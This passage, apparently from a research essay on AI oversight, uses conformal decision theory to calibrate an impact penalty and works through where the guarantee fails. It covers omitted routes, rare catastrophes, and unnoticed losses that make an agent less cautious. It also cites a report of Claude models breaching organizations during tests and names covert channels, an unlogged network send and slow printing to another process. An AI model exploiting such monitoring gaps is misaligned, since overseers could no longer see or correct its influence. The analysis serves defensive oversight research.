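The guarantee requires the family to be *eventually safe*. In the simplest case, this means that some level $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ prevents all losses at once, whatever the environment does. The proof takes only a few lines. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ decisions, starting from $\lambda_0$, gives

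$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

Once $\lambda$ reaches $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ there are no losses, so it falls again. A single adjustment can carry it past that level by at most $\eta$. If it starts no higher than $\lambda_{\text{safe}}+\eta$, the average loss is therefore at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}}-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

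This argument uses no transition probabilities, so it still holds if the environment changes or even works against the agent. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) gives a more general condition, under which the agent may need $K$ cautious decisions to bring the average loss down to an acceptable level. The 1 in the numerator then becomes $K$.

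If $\alpha = 0.05$, $\eta = 0.1$ and the starting level is 1 below the safe level, the bound after $T$ decisions is $0.05 + 11/T$. This is 0.16 after 100 decisions and 0.061 after 1,000.

The eventual safety condition can fail when the model omits a route. Raising $\lambda$, the weight on the AUP penalty, has no effect on the program in H, whose estimated penalty for sending is zero. The designer could add a fixed penalty of $0.01\lambda$ for every action other than the no-op. For a task reward of 0.05, the program would then stop sending once $\lambda$ exceeded 5, even though its model still omitted N. The fixed penalty has this advantage over one that relies entirely on the model, but it makes the agent reluctant to do anything when $\lambda$ is high.

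### A single unprecedented event

In the last numerical example, the guarantee permits up to 61 complete failures in 1,000 decisions. It does not restrict which decisions fail or limit how much harm one failure does beyond the maximum loss of 1. The adjustment also comes after the loss, so if the program in H starts with $\lambda = 0.67$ and the fixed charge, it sends at its first decision, before anyone has observed a bad outcome.

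Suppose the designer counts sending as one loss. After 1,000 decisions the average loss is 0.001, well below the target of 0.05, but the program is still in N. If the designer instead counts a loss at every step the program spends in N, no level of caution can stop the losses, because nothing brings the program back. The family is then not eventually safe, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Setting $\alpha$ to zero and starting at $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ would prevent the event, but the agent would then stay at the safe level forever.

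In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use conformal decision theory to adjust an AUP-like penalty in which overseers' scores replace attainable utilities. They caution that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend also monitoring individual actions.

The designer must also find out about the losses. Overman and Bayati show that if the designer learns of every loss within $D$ decisions, the delay adds at most $D/T$ to the bound. If nobody ever learns of a loss, the controller records a zero and lowers $\lambda$, by 0.005 per decision with the numbers above. An agent whose influence goes unnoticed therefore gradually becomes less cautious.

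### Routes missing from the measurer's model

Even when the real environment produces the outcomes, someone must still list what to measure. The decoder uses readings the auditor recorded, the questions about goals concern transitions the auditor named, and the controller responds to losses somebody noticed. The auditor's model of the test determines all three, and it can omit routes just as the agent's model can.

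Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). An auditor who recorded only events inside the intended test environment would have missed this kind of influence.

A separate log at the boundary of the system can record activity that a log inside the test environment misses. If the testers have forgotten that the program's machine has a network connection, a log kept at the physical network port will still show the traffic from "send". It would miss messages that the program passes to another process on the same machine by printing slowly.
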